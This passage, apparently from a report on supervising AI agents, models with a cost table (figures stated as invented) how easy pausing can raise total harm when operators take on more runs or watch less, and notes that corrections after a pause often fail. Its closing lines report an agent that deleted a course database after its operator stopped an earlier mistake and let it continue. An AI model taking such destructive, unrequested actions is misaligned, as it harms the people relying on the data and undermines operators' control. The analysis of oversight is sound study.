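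A small calculation shows how this could undo the benefit of pausing. If an operator supervises $N$ runs a week, a share $q$ of them goes wrong, the operator catches a share $c$ of the bad ones in time, and each bad run they miss does harm $H$, the expected harm per week is

$$N q (1-c) H$$

Suppose 5% of runs go wrong and each missed one costs $5,000. The other figures in the table are invented too.

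| | Costly stop | Cheap pause, same workload | Cheap pause, triple workload | Triple workload, less watching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs per week | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Runs that go wrong | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pauses per week | 2 | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| Bad runs caught in time | 50% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Harm per week | $2,500 | $1,500 | $4,500 | $9,000 |
| Harm per run | $125 | $75 | $75 | $150 |

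With the same workload, cheap pausing reduces harm by 40%, as intended. If the operator responds by tripling the workload, total harm rises to $4,500, even though each run is supervised as well as in the second column. To keep the total at $2,500, the operator would have to catch 83% of bad runs. The firm might accept the extra harm because it gets three times as much work done.

It should not accept the outcome in the last column, where each run is also more dangerous than before pausing became easy. A manager who tracked only the number of pauses would see it rise ninefold and might conclude that supervision had improved.

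*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that readily available rollbacks could also weaken developers' incentive to build effective oversight, because whoever runs the rollback system would bear part of the cost of a failure.

Finally, an operator may pause an agent that they should terminate. A pause preserves the agent's misunderstanding of its task along with its work, and it is tempting to give a quick correction and tell the agent to continue when terminating it would lose four hours of work. In tests by Zou and colleagues, even the best model often failed after such a correction. Alexey Grigorev's agent deleted the course database after Grigorev had stopped an earlier mistake and let the agent continue.
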